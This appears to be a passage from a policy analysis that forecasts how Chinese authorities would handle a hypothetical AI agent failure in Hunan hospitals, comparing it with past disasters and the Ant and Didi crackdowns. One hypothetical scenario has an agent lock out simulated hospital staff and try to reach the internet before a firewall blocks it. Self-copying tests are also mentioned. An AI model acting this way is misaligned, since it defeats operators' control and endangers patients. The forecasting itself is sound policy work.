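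Hospital directors and health officials in Hunan who had bought the agent without testing it would probably be punished. The province's party secretary would be safer than Hubei's was in 2020, unless he had tried to hide the failure or the public blamed him for the deaths. A famous victim could quickly put him at risk. The dismissals in Hubei sped up after Li Wenliang died.

Officials could keep the death toll low without falsifying anything. Suppose one of the five patients had a heart attack and died in an ambulance that two hospitals had turned away. Her death certificate would correctly give heart disease as the cause, and officials could leave her out of the toll. A similarly narrow definition of a COVID-19 death kept the official toll down in December 2022. An independent estimate would need to compare deaths in Hunan that week with deaths in an ordinary week, and those figures might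 not be public.

The two closest cases support different predictions about whether officials would publish a technical account. Investigators explained the Tianjin explosion in great detail within six months, whereas the promised findings on Baidu's taxis never seem to have appeared. The deaths in Hunan would create more pressure to publish than the stranded taxis did. But publishing could teach attackers how to disable a hospital, so officials would have a defensible reason for secrecy. They might well send the details privately to other developers, much as health officials sent the provinces 63 pages of secret instructions in January 2020.

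### If the incident stays in the laboratory

The same incident could instead happen in a simulation of the hospitals inside the company's laboratory, where engineers are testing the agent before release. The agent locks out the simulated staff, then looks for a way onto the internet, and a firewall stops it. The engineers learn something important about the agent, but nobody outside the company notices.

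The public would almost certainly not hear of this within a month. It is harder to say whether Beijing would. Chinese rules might not require a report, and even if the company made one, an official might not treat it as urgent. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank. The think tank accepts that people could lose control of advanced AI, but ranks the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term. Officials could overlook a warning about an AI agent as they overlooked Wuhan's first laboratory results in December 2019.

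The evidence from AI companies is mixed. ROME's developers published an account of their own agent's misbehaviour, and DeepSeek admitted several embarrassing things about its models in 2026. But according to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek had reportedly tested earlier models for their ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, and it did not publish those results. Companies seem willing to report odd behaviour in technical papers months later, but an agent that had just practised disabling hospitals would attract far more official attention, and a company planning to sell it would have much more to lose.

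An engineer could warn the public if the company kept silent. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley says that Chinese whistleblowers have essentially no protection and rarely succeed in raising public awareness. Jiang Yanyong is an important exception, since his letter helped end the concealment of SARS. But doctors at other hospitals had also seen SARS patients and could confirm his account. If an AI incident happened in a single test, the engineer would have only colleagues to confirm it.

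American companies might also keep quiet about a test that alarmed them. Hugging Face could speak up as a victim, but a laboratory incident has no victim to disclose it. Secrecy is a worse problem in China mainly because reporters and former employees have fewer safe ways to expose an incident.

It would count strongly against this prediction, and weaken the comparison with Wuhan, if a Chinese developer reported a blocked escape within days and regulators warned other companies without punishing that developer. Technical papers published months later are weaker evidence because the developer has had time to choose what to include.

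### Ant Group and Didi

Disasters may be the wrong comparison for predicting how the government would treat AI companies. It disciplined two of China's largest technology companies between 2020 and 2022, even though nobody had died in either case.

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. He also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to raise more than US$34 billion in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the offering the next day. The central bank later ordered Ant to become a financial holding company under its supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators fined the company about 7.1 billion yuan that July.

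Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, began trading on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. The CAC announced a cybersecurity review two days later and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app two days after that. By mid-July officials from seven government bodies, including the police and the Ministry of State Security, had moved into its offices. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. The next month the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan (about US$1.2 billion) for breaking data and security laws, and fined its chairman and its president 1 million yuan each. Didi could register new users again in January 2023.

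In both cases the central authorities acted directly against the company within days. No county or province had to pass a warning upward, and no large group of local officials lost their posts. The companies suffered huge losses but survived, and no senior executive at either went to prison over these cases. A disaster investigation usually produces more criminal charges and more public detail about who did what.

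The Ant and Didi cases are better guides to what would happen to the company after an AI incident than to the incident's first hours. Neither involved a sudden failure. Regulators knew what they objected to and could choose when to act, so the cases don't show how quickly an unwelcome surprise would reach Beijing.

The CAC's reported visits to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026 fit the Didi comparison quite well, since the fear in both cases was that sensitive data had gone to the United States. But the CAC may have become gentler with AI companies. According to Sheehan, China's leaders shifted their AI priorities from control towards catching up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They put the state planning commission in charge of coordinating AI policy, and the CAC greatly weakened its draft rules on generative AI. Sheehan warns that some of what he has heard about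 rivalries between the agencies is rumour. If he is right about the direction of this shift, the government would hesitate to cripple a leading AI developer for a year, as it crippled Didi.

An earlier crisis at Didi resembles the Hunan case more closely. In 2018, drivers for its carpooling service murdered two women passengers about three months apart. Didi suspended the service throughout China and dismissed two executives, and the government sent a team of inspectors to its offices. Didi brought the service back in stages from late 2019, with tighter safety checks. Despite national outrage, the authorities did not destroy the company. But drivers committed those murders, whereas in the Hunan case the company's own product would have caused the deaths.

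In the Hunan crisis, police would probably detain the managers responsible for the agent, as they did after the industrial disasters at Ruihai and Tianjiayi Chemical. The company would more likely be treated like Didi, with a closed investigation, a long suspension of the product and a large fine. Its size would matter a great deal. Sanlu collapsed after the milk scandal, but other dairies could take over its customers. China has few companies that can build the most advanced AI models, and the leadership thinks it needs them to compete with the United States.

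This mixed prediction is less certain than those about the first day. If a court jailed the founder of a major developer, the disasters would have been the better guide throughout. Neither comparison would have been much use if the developer lost one contract and otherwise carried on as before.

### Whether control over AI developers would last

After the Hunan failure, the government might forbid new installations, put inspectors inside the largest developers and require tests before the release of any powerful agent. Some of these measures would probably last longer than others.

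China would probably lift the restrictions on installations first. Both freezes on new robotaxi permits, in late 2024 and in 2026, ended within months. Pressure to relax the restrictions would come from the local governments that had subsidised AI companies and from the national targets for using AI. Shanxi's coal mines are an even clearer example, because the governor soon wanted them back at full output.

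Technical rules last longer. In June 2026, while the second freeze was still in force, officials finished a mandatory national standard for self-driving systems and submitted it for approval. According to ifeng, it would require a car that loses its connection to handle the situation without remote help, which addresses the reported cause of the Wuhan breakdown. The crackdown on Didi also led to a lasting rule. Since February 2022, online platforms with personal data on more than a million users have needed a security review before they list their shares abroad.

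Such rules can take years to have their full effect. Sheehan traces China's requirement to label AI-generated content from a 2021 regulation, which the authorities hardly enforced, to detailed standards in autumn 2025. The first rules after an AI disaster might also look weak, and observers could conclude too soon that nothing had changed.

Chatham House compared the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 and found that power tends to become concentrated during a crisis, but only temporarily. Governments mostly speed up existing procedures, and reforms last if enough of the people involved have an interest in keeping them. The easiest reform would be to add tests for dangerous abilities to the existing security assessment, which Zhang and colleagues want regulators to do anyway. The government could well adopt such tests, and make them binding, within two years of the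 Hunan failure.

Whether the inspectors would stay is the hardest part to predict. Closing coal mines reduces output and gives the government little in return, but controlling AI developers also gives it influence over what people read and over a technology it considers strategic. Jamestown Foundation argues that Beijing was tying the most advanced models to party-state governance before any crisis. Some officials would therefore want to keep the new powers even after the hospitals were safe.

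Public opinion might support them. Sheehan's contacts independently told him that a 2024 dispute over robotaxis in Wuhan had changed how officials thought about AI and jobs. The dispute consisted mostly of an open letter from a taxi company and a few weeks of anger online. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking and cancelling rides, but he could not confirm it. If such a small dispute could influence policy, relaxing controls soon after patients had died would be politically awkward.

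Xi's role could matter most. Zero-COVID lasted too long partly because he had claimed it as his policy and officials could not safely question it. If he took command of an AI emergency and credited strict control of developers with ending it, those controls might also stay in place after they stopped being useful. Officials could relax the controls more easily if a vice-premier handled the emergency, as with most of the industrial accidents.

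The freeze on new installations would probably end within a year, while compulsory testing would stay. Inspectors might remain at the largest developers for longer. A freeze still in force after two years, with no law to replace it, would count against the prediction about the freeze. The prediction about testing would fail if the government lifted its restrictions and added no binding rule within two years.

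An incident confined to Hunan would also be unlikely to produce binding international rules. Chatham House thinks crises are most likely to produce such rules when they harm all major powers equally and have a clear cause. COVID-19 harmed everyone, but governments argued about its origin and blamed one another, and little durable cooperation followed. A failure that hurt only Chinese patients would give Washington less reason to accept limits on its own companies, unless American hospitals used the same agent.
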